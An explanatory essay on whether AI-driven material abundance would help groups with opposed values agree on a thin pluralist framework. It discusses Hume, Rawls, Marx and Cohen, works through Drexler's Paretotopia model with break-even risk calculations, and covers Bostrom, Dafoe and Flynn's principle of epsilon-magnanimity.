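# Would AI-driven abundance make it easier to agree on a pluralist settlement?

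## The claim that plenty makes agreement easier

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence argue that advanced AI could make people with opposed values more willing to live under shared rules. They reason that if AI greatly increased the world's resources, every group could have most of what it wants without taking anything from its rivals, and fighting over shares would risk a great deal for a small gain. The idea has old roots in political philosophy. How widely it applies depends on what people are disagreeing about.

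Two villages in a dry country might both claim the only well. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that people in such places may treat water as property and leave land free to all, because they have more land than they can use and very little water. Once the villages can drill as many wells as they like, they have no reason to fight over the first one.

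Now suppose that both villages hold the same hill sacred, and each believes that only its own rites belong there. More hills would not help, since neither village wants another one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of hopeful scenarios for a world transformed by AI, gives a lottery as the standard answer to such disputes, but says that the lottery's proponents have not specified how to set it up or enforce it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any task a person can.) Much of the debate about abundance is over what share of the world's serious conflicts resemble the dispute over the hill rather than the one over the well.

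### The terms

The quarrel over the well is zero-sum because one village's gain is the other's loss. A situation is positive-sum when all sides can gain together, as the villages would if they shared the cost of a drilling rig. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement when it leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, each judged by its own preferences. Suppose one village's income rises by half while the other's rises a thousandfold. This is a Pareto improvement if each village cares only about its own income. But if the first village minds being so far behind, or cannot bear what the second does with its money, it may not be one, even though both villages are richer.

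Abundance here means that advanced AI increases the resources available to people on the order of a thousandfold. This is supposed to reduce conflict because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a resource adds less value than the one before. For example, a household needs its first barrel of water to survive, but it uses the tenth to wash clothes and the hundredth to water flowers. People will risk their lives to get the first barrel, but they will make little effort to get the hundredth.

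A pluralist settlement is a lasting agreement among groups with different values to live under a thin framework, which is a small set of shared rules that lets them pursue those values without agreeing on which are right. The framework might forbid violence and theft and set a procedure for resolving boundary disputes, while leaving each group to decide how to worship and raise its children.

A lasting settlement risks lock-in, a state in which a choice of rules or values becomes very hard to reverse, for instance because AI systems uphold it. People who favour pluralism usually do so partly because they fear that one group will lock in its values for everybody. Yet, as *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out, a rule that nobody may impose permanent values has to be close to permanent itself. The survey partly answers this by treating the framework like a constitution, which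 a broad consensus can amend with effort, but it adds that if the bar for amendment is high enough, the framework is effectively locked in.

### The argument in five steps

The best-known version of this claim is in the engineer Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and others have built variants on it. They share the following basic argument.

1. Advanced AI multiplies the resources available to people many times over.
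2. Most values need only a limited amount of resources.
3. So every group can gain greatly at the same time.
4. So fighting over shares is a bad bet: victory adds little to what a fair share would have given, and defeat may cost everything.
5. So nearly everyone can accept a thin framework.

The first step is an empirical claim about physics, engineering and economics, and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's values. The second concerns how much better a person or group thinks it is to have twice the resources. Values are satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully, and linear if twice the resources are always twice as good. How many people hold each kind of value is also an empirical question, but growth alone does not turn a linear value into a satiable one.

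Step three does not quite follow from the first two, because a group may receive none of the increase even if the total grows a thousandfold. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises this objection to schemes in which AI agents would bargain on people's behalf. It argues that bargaining can produce outcomes that are efficient but very unfair, and that if the powerful use a head start to secure structural advantages, universal growth does not help those who started behind. The argument therefore needs a separate account of who gets what.

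The fourth step depends on both values and facts. How much more a winner's share is worth than a fair one depends on how quickly marginal utility falls, and whether an attack is likely to succeed depends on weapons, alliances and secrecy. A group certain of winning without losses would gain from an attack even if it valued the extra resources very little. The survey therefore attaches two conditions to the argument: power must stay so widely spread that no single actor can impose an outcome, and holding on to what one has must be easier than taking what others have.

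The fifth step is the largest leap, because a group that declines to attack has not yet agreed to anything. Rival states have often kept the peace for decades without settling their quarrel, each waiting for a better moment. To get from a truce to a settlement, the parties need to find terms, check one another's compliance and punish breaches. The survey's hope for this rests on "coordination tech", such as AI agents that act as cheap, permanent negotiators for every person and group. Whether that would work is an empirical question, but the fifth step again depends on values too, because a thin framework permits one's neighbours to live in ways one may think wicked. The first four steps treat other people only as competitors for resources, so somebody who cares how others pray, or how they treat their daughters or their animals, could accept all four and still reject the fifth.

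### Scarcity in Hume and Rawls

Hume imagined a world where nature supplied everyone, without work or uncertainty, with whatever the greediest appetite could want. He thought nobody there would ever have dreamed of justice, by which he chiefly meant the rules of property. Justice would be "an idle ceremonial", because a person who lost something to someone else could reach for something equally valuable.

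The reasoning holds for goods that have substitutes, and Hume's examples (air, water, land in an empty country) all do. His remarks on the sea show a further limit, which is that plenty of one good can shift the dispute to another that is still scarce. Defenders of free navigation argued that ships do not use up the ocean. Hume in effect agreed, but replied that the profits of navigation are not inexhaustible, and so states went on claiming exclusive dominion over the water. His thought experiment also assumes people who get along easily. They spend their time on music, poetry, contemplation, conversation, mirth and friendship, and none of them wants to convert or rule the others.

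Two centuries later, the American philosopher John Rawls took over Hume's account in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971) and divided it into two parts. The circumstances of justice, as he called them, are the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary. The objective circumstances are that many people share a territory, that their powers are similar enough for no one to dominate the rest, that all are vulnerable to attack, and that scarcity is moderate, so cooperation is beneficial but produces less than people demand. The subjective circumstances are that people have their own plans of life, which lead them to make conflicting claims, and that they differ in religion, philosophy and politics. Rawls added that these aims need not be selfish. The ideals of saints and heroes can be "as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests", and he called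 conflicts over them the most tragic of all. Disputes about justice would disappear only in an association of saints who agreed on a common ideal.

Abundance removes the scarcity on the first list but leaves people's plans and creeds unchanged. In Rawls's summary, questions of justice arise when both conditions hold, so that people make conflicting claims to the division of advantages *and* scarcity is moderate. On that wording, a world of plenty would have little need for his theory of fair shares. But disagreement about the good can outlast scarcity because it doesn't depend on shares. Two saints with unlimited bread can still disagree about which faith the city's schools should teach and whether its shops may open on the holy day.

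Disagreement need not lead to conflict, since plenty can give people with opposing ideals enough room to live apart, and they may then get along very well. But under Rawls's second condition, it doesn't follow that people who lack nothing have nothing left to fight about. Rawls later set scarcity aside when he asked about deep disagreement. Jan Kandiyali's *What Makes Communism Possible* quotes the question that opens Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which asks how citizens profoundly divided by incompatible religious, philosophical and moral doctrines can maintain a stable and just society. Anyone designing a pluralist settlement would have to answer that question however rich the citizens were.

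Rawls's objective list also includes rough equality of power, which matters for AI. Hume had illustrated this condition by imagining a species of rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of its resentment. Humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, he wrote, but the creatures would have no rights or property and would hold what they had only by permission. He thought this was plainly the situation of animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to see their relation to American Indians in the same way. If AI ended the scarcity that divides people but also gave one group overwhelming strength, that group might have no need to bargain with others or deal with them as equals.

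### Marx's abundance and Cohen's objection

Karl Marx gave plenty a larger political role than Hume had. His *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, comments written in 1875 on the platform of the German socialists, describes communism as arriving in two phases. In the first, after deductions for common needs such as schools and health services, workers receive certificates for their labour and exchange them for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. This equal standard produces unequal results, because a stronger worker earns more and a worker with several children has less for each member of the family. Marx thought these defects were unavoidable at first but would disappear in a higher phase, when labour had become "life's prime want" and the springs of cooperative wealth flowed "more abundantly". Only then could society adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each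 according to his needs!" He criticised the demand for a "fair distribution" in the meantime, noting that the bourgeois call the present distribution fair and that socialist sects have the most varied notions of fairness. He also thought it was a mistake to put the main stress on distribution at all.

In *Equality*, a lecture on the Marxism he had grown up around, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that this confidence did lasting damage. Marxists believed that two trends made equality inevitable. The working class would grow until it could abolish class society, and productive power would grow until people could take whatever they needed from a common store without depriving anyone else. Since they expected equality to come anyway, they spent little time on why it was right or what it required.

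Cohen judged that both predictions had failed. Technical knowledge kept growing, but in his view the Earth's resources are too limited for production to keep pace. The people who produced society's wealth also ceased to be the people in greatest need. Socialists then found that they had been treating "I made this" and "I need this" as one claim, and that they had no worked-out principle for choosing between the two when they conflicted. *Analytical Marxism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, argues that Marxists could neglect political philosophy only while they expected abundance and a working-class revolt to carry humanity beyond what Rawls called the circumstances of justice.

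Cohen described Marx's solution as a "technological fix", but Kandiyali argues that it relied mainly on a change in motive. On his reading, people under communism fulfil themselves by supplying what others need for their own fulfilment, and productive power has to be reasonably high but not immense. Kandiyali also doubts that plenty would be enough even if it came, since somebody would still have to look after children, the old and the sick. If he is right, Marx gives the abundance argument less support than he appears to, because his solution depends in large part on a change in what people want.

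Cohen's objection applies only partly to the modern argument. His point about the planet's limits has lost some force, because the modern argument needs a very large increase, not a limitless one, and because Drexler looks to the energy and materials of the whole solar system. His point about neglected principles still applies in full. People who count on plenty to settle their differences may have no terms ready if it comes late or reaches only some of them.

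### Who makes the claim now

Leaders of AI companies mostly assert the first step and express hopes about the third. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the central question was now how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and useful for every person and organisation. They want everyone to have the chance of "a meaningful share" in the resulting prosperity, and they concede that a transformative technology can concentrate power as well as spread it. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman envisioned intelligence sold as a utility, like water or electricity, in a "forever deflationary world" where measured GDP might plummet. In April Fortune (2026) described an OpenAI policy paper that suggested public wealth funds and shorter working weeks, and cited critics who saw the paper as a cover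 for "regulatory nihilism". These proposals concern how to produce and share wealth, but do not address what people with opposed religions or moralities would agree to once they had it.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes that complaint about the industry in general. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk or Altman describe AI going well, they point to cured diseases, solved energy problems, better education and less work. The survey considers these worth having but says that this "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus ignores the hard questions. Positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people, stay zero-sum however rich everyone becomes. A world where AI cures cancer and changes nothing else is probably unstable, because someone will push further. The question of who would govern also remains unsettled.

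The survey is more favorable to the abundance argument itself, which it lists as one of five main families of hopeful vision and considers compatible with liberal pluralism. The main concern it raises is timing, because future plenty restrains people today only if they believe in it firmly enough to act on it. A government that doubts the thousandfold gain, or expects to be cut out of it, may prefer to seize what it can beforehand. The survey suggests that this "last scramble" could be the most dangerous phase, since AI would be advancing quickly while the means of cooperation were still unfinished.

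## Drexler's model of a thousandfold gain

Drexler presented his version of the argument in a 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, and again in August 2024 in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. Both times he used the same small model, in which two parties, A and B, divide a stock of resources. Each cares only about the size of its own holding, and the only thing that varies is how much the stock will grow. He grants that the model captures only one facet of a complex reality, but it is simple enough that anyone can check the effect of growth with a calculator.

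### Three sizes of pie

Drexler begins with a fixed stock of one unit, divided between two parties, A and B. He plots A's holding on one axis and B's on the other, so every possible division lies on a straight line. Along this line, one party gains exactly what the other loses, as in the ordinary zero-sum picture of a fight over resources.

Drexler then lets the stock grow by 50%. If each party began with 0.5, both can now gain, and any division that gives each side between a third and two-thirds of the new total is a Pareto improvement. But a party can still gain more by being greedy. If it takes 90%, it ends up with 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. Growth of 50% is already a lot by ordinary standards. At the world economy's usual pace, which Drexler puts at about 3.5% a year, it takes twelve years.

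Finally, the stock grows a thousandfold. A party that takes 90% now leaves the other with 100 units, two hundred times what it started with. Either side gains if it gets more than 0.05% of the total. Drexler points out that two kinds of greed have switched positions on the graph. Taking all the growth and leaving the other party where it was is milder than taking 90% of everything when the stock grows by 50%, but far harsher when it grows a thousandfold. The two leave the other party equally well off when the stock grows fivefold, because a tenth of the new total then equals half of the old one.

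Drexler measures the value of a party's holding by its logarithm, so every doubling is equally valuable. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. A party that accepts half of the enlarged total gets those ten, and a party that takes 90% gets about 0.85 of a doubling more. With 50% growth, half of the total brings only 0.58 of a doubling, so the same extra 0.85 more than doubles the gain.

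Drexler calls the part of the graph where both parties have gained enormously "Paretotopia". This region contains many possible divisions of the gains, and the model gives no basis for calling any one of them right. In the 2024 article, he describes such outcomes as leaving almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off. The "almost" is sensible, since no change this large could please everyone. But under the strict definition of a Pareto improvement, anyone who would lose can object, and Drexler doesn't say whose objections would be set aside.

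### How much risk a grab can bear

Drexler then argues that a party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance and that, given the chance of failure, it does better to aim for a split the others find reasonably fair. He does not estimate that chance. The following illustration, which is not Drexler's, shows how large it has to be for his argument to hold.

Each party starts with 0.5, and resources are about to grow by a factor G. If the parties split the total fairly, each gets 0.5G. If one of them tries for 90% and succeeds, it gets 0.9G. If it fails, the conflict destroys the growth and the grabber is back at 0.5. Write u(x) for the value of holding x, and p for the chance of failure. Grabbing is exactly as good as sharing when

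(1 − p) × u(0.9G) + p × u(0.5) = u(0.5G)

and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p = [u(0.9G) − u(0.5G)] / [u(0.9G) − u(0.5)]

The numerator is how much more a successful grab is worth than a fair share, and the denominator is how much more it is worth than a failed one. If the chance of failure is above p, grabbing has a lower expected value than accepting a fair share.

The answer depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value, so the table gives break-even risks for three kinds of party: one with Drexler's logarithmic utility, one with satiable values (here u = −1/x, which rises towards zero but never reaches it), and one with linear values.

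| Growth factor G | Logarithmic (u = ln x) | Satiable (u = −1/x) | Linear (u = x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 47% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 4.7% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.04% | 44% |

With 50% growth, a party with logarithmic utility should grab unless it thinks failure is more likely than success. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter it, and a one-in-two-thousand chance is enough to deter a party with satiable values. Drexler's claim holds up well for both parties, but it fails for a party with linear values, whose break-even risk of failure never drops below four-ninths, however large the growth.

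Most of the drop in the logarithmic column comes from the first tenfold gain, which lowers the break-even risk from 59% to 20%. The next hundredfold lowers it by only twelve more points. So Drexler could keep most of the effect while asking his audience to believe in a much smaller gain.

At a threshold of 8%, a party would have to be more than 92% sure of winning before a grab made sense. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, argues that nobody in an AI race could justifiably be that sure, because no competitor can predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals may develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. He adds that if one power did become confident of winning, an adversary might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first. This is a good argument that leaders shouldn't be so confident, but the calculation depends on how confident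 they actually are. Plenty of leaders have started wars they were sure of winning and then lost.

A grab is risky only if the victim resists, and in Drexler's model abundance also weakens the victim's reasons for resisting, a consequence he doesn't discuss. Suppose A demands 90%, and B can either accept the remaining tenth or risk destroying the growth by fighting for half. With 50% growth, B should fight whatever the odds, because a tenth of the total is less than it would have after losing. With thousandfold growth and logarithmic utility, a tenth already gives B about three-quarters of the benefit of a fair half, so B should fight only if the risk of destroying the growth is below 23%. Drexler told his audience that someone could take a large share and everyone would still be far ahead. That is true, but A could use the same argument to press B to accept a tenth.

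B's position is still stronger. B should tolerate a 23% risk to get its half, while A should tolerate only 8% to get its 90%, so if both know this, A should back down first. With satiable values the relative gap is wider, at 0.4% for B and 0.04% for A. But this protects B only as long as A believes that B would fight.

### One large decision or many small ones

In the logarithmic column, the value of 90% minus the value of 50% is ln(0.9G) − ln(0.5G). The G cancels, so the difference is ln 1.8, or 0.59, whether the pie has grown by half or a thousandfold. Abundance therefore gives people more to lose by gambling, because the fair share is so much better than the starting point, but it does not make the larger share any less attractive.

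Drexler acknowledges this, saying that the extra value looks small "as seen from the initial position". A footnote explains the phrase with the example of someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one scenario, she either stays at $100,000 or goes up to $200,000. In the other, she goes up to either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that a utility function that ignores a person's starting position becomes unreliable over such large changes. He adds that his argument depends on decision-makers facing what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion, and that a series of small decisions would be different.

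The footnote's point about what most people would care about is evidence that the value of extra money falls faster than a logarithmic function implies, at least for personal consumption. If so, the satiable column of the table is closer to the truth, and Drexler's case is stronger than he makes it. The footnote's other point, the assumption of a single decision, concerns timing, and he needs it whichever column is right.

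Suppose the thousandfold gain arrives as ten successive doublings. The parties can share or grab at each one, and a failed grab destroys only the growth from that doubling. The break-even risk is then 46% at every doubling with logarithmic utility, and 31% with satiable values. If growth is 3.5% a year and the parties decide every year, the logarithmic figure rises to 94%, so only near-certain failure would deter a grabber. Although people end up a thousand times richer than their ancestors, no single decision ever puts the whole thousandfold gain at risk.

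Drexler's argument gets some support if values are satiable. By the tenth doubling, winning or losing makes little difference to a party with such values, so any fixed downside to a grab, such as a small danger to its leaders' lives, would lead it to choose peace. With logarithmic utility, however, a successful grab is worth as much at the end as at the beginning.

Drexler's model applies better to war between great powers than to everyday politics in a rich world. A state that must choose between signing a treaty and racing for permanent dominance faces something like the model's single decision, because the choice settles its prospects for decades. But disputes over taxes, budgets and public services recur every year, and the parties to them rarely think their whole future is at stake.

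### What a failed grab has to cost

The table also rests on the assumption that a failed grab wipes out the growth. Suppose instead that the growth happens regardless, and the loser ends up with 10% of the enlarged total. The break-even risk then does not depend on G. It is ln 1.8 / ln 9, or 27%, for logarithmic utility, 10% for satiable values and 50% for linear values. Abundance no longer deters anyone from attempting a grab, because a party that fails still gets its share of the growth.

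Drexler's argument therefore works only if conflict endangers the growth itself. He gives global destruction as an example of what a conflict might cause, which is reasonable for a war between nuclear powers. But many power grabs are less destructive, and the argument is weakest against people who expect to take over without breaking anything. If a faction takes over a government in a quiet coup, or a company uses its lead in AI to gain control over everyone else's supply, the data centres and factories may keep running throughout.

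At the other extreme, a war may be destructive enough to deter people even without abundance. Suppose that a failed grab leaves the grabber with only a tenth of what it started with. Under logarithmic utility, the break-even risk is then 20% with no growth and 6% with a thousandfold gain. Growth still helps, but most of the deterrence comes from the fear of ruin. Drexler's model matters most for conflicts between these extremes, where fighting would sacrifice future gains but leave most present wealth intact.

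### What is credible and what is realistic

In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, Drexler argues that stability may depend on reducing competition for resources, and that this more or less requires people to recognise the prospect of abundance.

In 2018 Drexler contrasted "credible" technologies, which policymakers are willing to discuss, with "realistic" ones, which physics and engineering allow, and said that the two sets did not overlap at all. He proposed discussing milder versions of the realistic technologies. An analyst who would lose her audience by mentioning 10^26 watts, which is energy on the scale of the solar system, can talk about very cheap solar power. She can discuss asteroid mining instead of the use of all the solar system's materials, and wide use of high-end AI instead of superintelligent services. Drexler expects the milder versions to raise many of the same policy questions,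 so answers worked out for them would also help with the realistic technologies.

Drexler wants this work done before officials need it. He borrows the diplomats' distinction between "track one", which is official policy, and "track two", in which analysts and other unofficial figures explore what their governments can't yet propose. Those in track two would draft agreements and contingency plans that suit interests as far apart as those of the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. Officials could ignore the drafts for years. But Drexler expects that "reality will give a hard shove" when AI visibly transforms production. He expects old assumptions to collapse and quarrels like the one over the South China Sea to begin to look absurd. Officials would then ask what to do, and the plans would already be written.

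His December 2024 article develops this into a scenario. Preparation begins with studies and unofficial talks while governments keep competing, since Drexler thinks it would be unrealistic to ask them to stop. Growing uncertainty then forces governments to reconsider. Security establishments take up the new plans, AI speeds up the detailed work, and the great powers reach an arrangement that preserves their autonomy. He notes that a credible timetable for such a shift in military posture might be years, while a realistic one might be a few months. Fortunately, he says, most of the preparation for the slow version also serves the fast one.

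*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-standing admirer, calls this approach "strategic judo". Drexler wants to arrange things so that governments push towards a good outcome themselves, rather than having to be pushed. The essay also lists topics he says little about, including how a world with such powerful technology could go badly wrong and how far economic power will concentrate if only a few companies can afford the largest models. Its author would like to know which concrete actions are steps towards a Paretotopian world and which are steps away from it.

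A great advantage of the approach is that nobody has to be persuaded of anything very strange today. Its weakness is timing, because Drexler wants the pivot to come late but before a crisis, and there may be little time between the two. The evidence that finally convinces governments of a thousandfold gain will also convince them that a lead in AI is worth having. If that evidence arrives when one country is already far ahead, that country may decide it no longer needs a treaty.

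### Would a government believe it today?

At 3.5% growth a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 200 years, which is further ahead than governments plan. Drexler accepts that ordinary growth cannot support his argument. He says AI creates a new prospect of gains of several orders of magnitude within the period that decision-makers consider. His argument therefore depends on growth speeding up enormously and on people in power expecting it to.

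Current statistics give little support for that. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the economy's actual path with one in which investment in data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. The buildout alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, largely because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom brought the figure to about 0.6%. These figures cover the effects of spending on AI and of people feeling richer because of it. They leave out any gains in workers' productivity from AI, and Furman calls the signs of those so far "debatable and not large".

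Other estimates agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. It attributes the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, US productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

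Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), reports that Furman expects US labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. A thousandfold gain in total output would take 280 years at 2.5% annual growth, and more than 70 years even at 10%.

None of this refutes Drexler, who is describing what happens once AI has automated most research and production. Furman himself thinks the economy is using only a fraction of what existing models can do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people often argue for world economic growth of more than 30% a year by assuming only that AI matches human abilities, though it adds that only a few people did the influential analyses. At 30% a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 26 years, which is within the length of a political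 career.

But Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also describes a large gap in the case for anything faster. Forecasters who have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become have hardly considered how difficult it is to build particular physical technologies, such as swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. Even an AI that was a brilliant engineer could have to wait for mines and factories. The one public exception Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build. He finds that the system could double in a matter of weeks. At a month per doubling, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. But this is one design for one part of an economy, and a world with a thousand times as much electricity would not automatically have a thousand times as much of everything else.

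Sceptics can point to Drexler's forecasting record. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader recalled thirty-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler ranked last, having expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and revived cryonics patients by now. His defenders replied that he had foreseen a global hypertext system in 1986, that being wrong by a factor of two would still be impressive, and that he has almost entirely stopped giving dates. The last reply is fair and fits his stated interest in options over predictions, but it doesn't help him much here, because a government deciding whether to share or to fight needs to know roughly when the gains will come.

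Governments may not need to be sure of the gain, however. Suppose a party with logarithmic utility gives the thousandfold gain only a 10% chance and otherwise expects growth of 50%. Its break-even risk falls from 59% to 36%, or to 14% if it gives the gain a 50% chance. Even modest belief in the gain discourages many gambles, so Drexler's track-two analysts would be useful even if they left most officials unconvinced.

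### A narrower claim

Drexler restated the argument more cautiously around the turn of 2025–26 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of the newsletter series. In the 2018 talk, he had looked forward to a time when everyone would know that fighting over things is worthless. He now writes that the prospect of abundance "can't eliminate competition, but can blunt incentives for existential gambles". A footnote lists the conditions: logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains, and a single large move instead of a series of small steps.

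Drexler also says that abundance addresses motivation but not security, and he does not expect cooperation to follow automatically. A country that has no wish to rob its neighbour may still arm itself because it can't tell what the neighbour wants. He proposes defensive weapons and verification to solve that problem.

The revised claim is easier to defend, but it covers much less of what a pluralist settlement would have to deal with. The two parties in the model want only resources. Drexler had already acknowledged in 2024 that real wars have other causes, including religion, ethnicity and old grievances. He thinks these grew out of competition for land over thousands of years but long ago became independent of it, and that the effects of that competition would persist indefinitely even if it ended.

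## Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on values that cost little to satisfy

Drexler's model has two parties, each strong enough to try for nearly everything, but most groups are much weaker. A small religious order, a poor country or a campaign against factory farming could never win a fight over the future, and a stronger power would risk little by ignoring it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer an argument that covers such groups. They assume that this century may bring superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence and can do almost all human work, and ask what policies would then be good.

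### The vector-field method

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who start from many different political views. They don't argue for one standard by which to judge policies, such as equality or liberty, as political philosophers often do. They compare their approach to a vector field, which attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows how someone who holds that position should adjust her priorities.

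Suppose a voter now gives economic equality an emphasis of X. Under the special circumstances Y that advanced AI would create, she should give it an emphasis of f_Y(X). The function might add a fixed amount, so that a socialist and a libertarian both emphasise equality more but remain as far apart as before. Or it might change what they mean by equality, if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others start to. The method works only if the adjustments follow a pattern. If every ideology needed a separate one, f would be only a "lookup table".

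In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues exclude cases where new circumstances give A more reason than usual to harm B, and B more reason to harm A. The resulting advice would be "attack each other more", which nobody would want everyone to follow. Excluding it is sensible in a list of desirable policies, but it means we can't use the list to predict whether rivals will fight.

### Three principles for dividing the gains

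Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's first principle on allocation, universal benefit, is based on shared risk. Superintelligence might destroy humanity, and a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk. Fairness therefore requires that she also get a share of the benefits if things go well. The principle covers everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence and anyone else the transition could harm. It doesn't set the size of the share.

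Continuity is a principle against upheaval. Wealth and power might become far more concentrated, because AI would shift income from workers to owners of capital, because the first developer might gain a decisive lead, or because automated policing would let rulers do without public support. Wealth might also change hands at random. Not everyone has reason to mind that, since the poor would gain on average, as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn concede in a footnote. They reply that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, which a few poor people trading places with a few rich ones wouldn't provide.

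Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people should want to insure one another while nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good reason to agree early, because a company that knows it is about to win doesn't need insurance.

The principle that matters most for a pluralist settlement is epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It calls for satisfying a wide range of values when doing so takes only a tiny fraction of total resources. The values must be satiable, and people must have little objection to them apart from the resources needed to satisfy them.

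In the main numerical example, 5% of world output pays for an income of $40,000 a year for every person alive. With 7.6 billion people, this would require an economy of about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times the 2017 world economy, depending on the measure used, or about six doublings. If the economy grew a thousandfold, the same incomes would take less than 0.4% of output.

In another example, a state is so rich that spending 0.1% of its GDP on aid could give everyone in the world an excellent life. The same share from a poor state makes little difference to anyone. For the rich state, raising aid from nothing to 0.1% could matter enormously, while raising it from 0.1% to 10% might hardly matter. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that encouraging higher levels of altruism may be more important today, but that in a world of plenty the most important thing is to make sure the level is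 not zero.

### Granting small claims

Drexler's calculation shows when trying to seize nearly everything isn't worth the risk. Epsilon-magnanimity concerns what the strong will give to people who can't threaten them. It relies on a very small amount of goodwill rather than deterrence, so it would still apply if one party had already won.

How small a concern is enough depends on the giver's own values. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and a little about animals. As GDP rises, she eventually acts against factory farming, and at extravagant levels of wealth any concern for animals is enough. Suppose that humane farming costs 1% of today's economy and that the planner has logarithmic utility. Today the reform lowers her utility by about 0.01. After a thousandfold expansion, spending the same sum lowers it by only 0.00001, so a thousandth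 as much concern for animals is enough. But if her other values are linear in resources, the reform lowers her utility by as much as before, and growth doesn't make her more generous. The argument therefore works only if the claims are satiable and extra resources have lost much of their value to the giver.

Abundance would also make spiteful values easier to satisfy, such as a ruler's faint wish to persecute a minority. The principle excludes values that meet direct opposition, but a ruler with enough power could ignore that exclusion.

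Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to bring about such a future. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or one overwhelmingly powerful actor could happen to be slightly generous. Only the first looks like a settlement. In the second, the powerful actor would feed and house everyone, but people would hold what they have only by its permission, like the weak creatures in Hume's thought experiment.

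If enough goodwill exists, a small share of the new wealth could satisfy many values. After a thousandfold expansion, 1% of the total is ten times everything that exists today. That could meet claims to basic welfare, such as a good income and medical care for all. It could also pay to protect animals, including wild ones, and support the projects of particular communities, such as a monastery, a language with few speakers or a cathedral that takes three centuries to build. It could not satisfy a church that wants every child on Earth raised in its faith, because other parents would object however much money the church had.

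### Plenty per head

These sums are totals, and what each claimant receives also depends on how many claimants there are. For most of history, populations grew enough to use up nearly every gain. DeLong (2017) writes in *Rethinking Productivity Growth* that almost all human populations lived near subsistence between 7000 BC and AD 1500, on less than $1.50 a day in today's money. Economists call this a Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep straining resources.

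People now are about twenty times richer on average, and there is little sign that population growth will make biological humans poor again. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on a history blog, explains that Malthus generalised from the rapid population growth that occurs when death rates fall before birth rates do. Each society so far has gone through this phase only once. In the essay's forecast, world population peaks at around 10.5 billion this century while living standards continue to rise.

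The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is a passing phase. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he revisits his earlier essay "This is the Dreamtime", where he predicted that our distant descendants would live closer to subsistence, as our distant ancestors did. Rich nations have fewer children, but some subgroups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster, and faster-growing groups eventually make up more of the population. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he says that the Amish and Haredim have long doubled every two decades. At that rate, a group takes about 200 years to grow a thousandfold, and a small one would need even longer to affect the world average much, so a society has time to respond.

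Digital minds would leave much less time before population growth used up the gains. Bostrom and colleagues use the term for minds that run on computers and may matter morally in their own right. People could copy them as easily as other software if they had the hardware to run them. If their population doubled every year, it would grow 1,024-fold in ten years and use up a thousandfold economic gain, unless the economy kept growing as fast.

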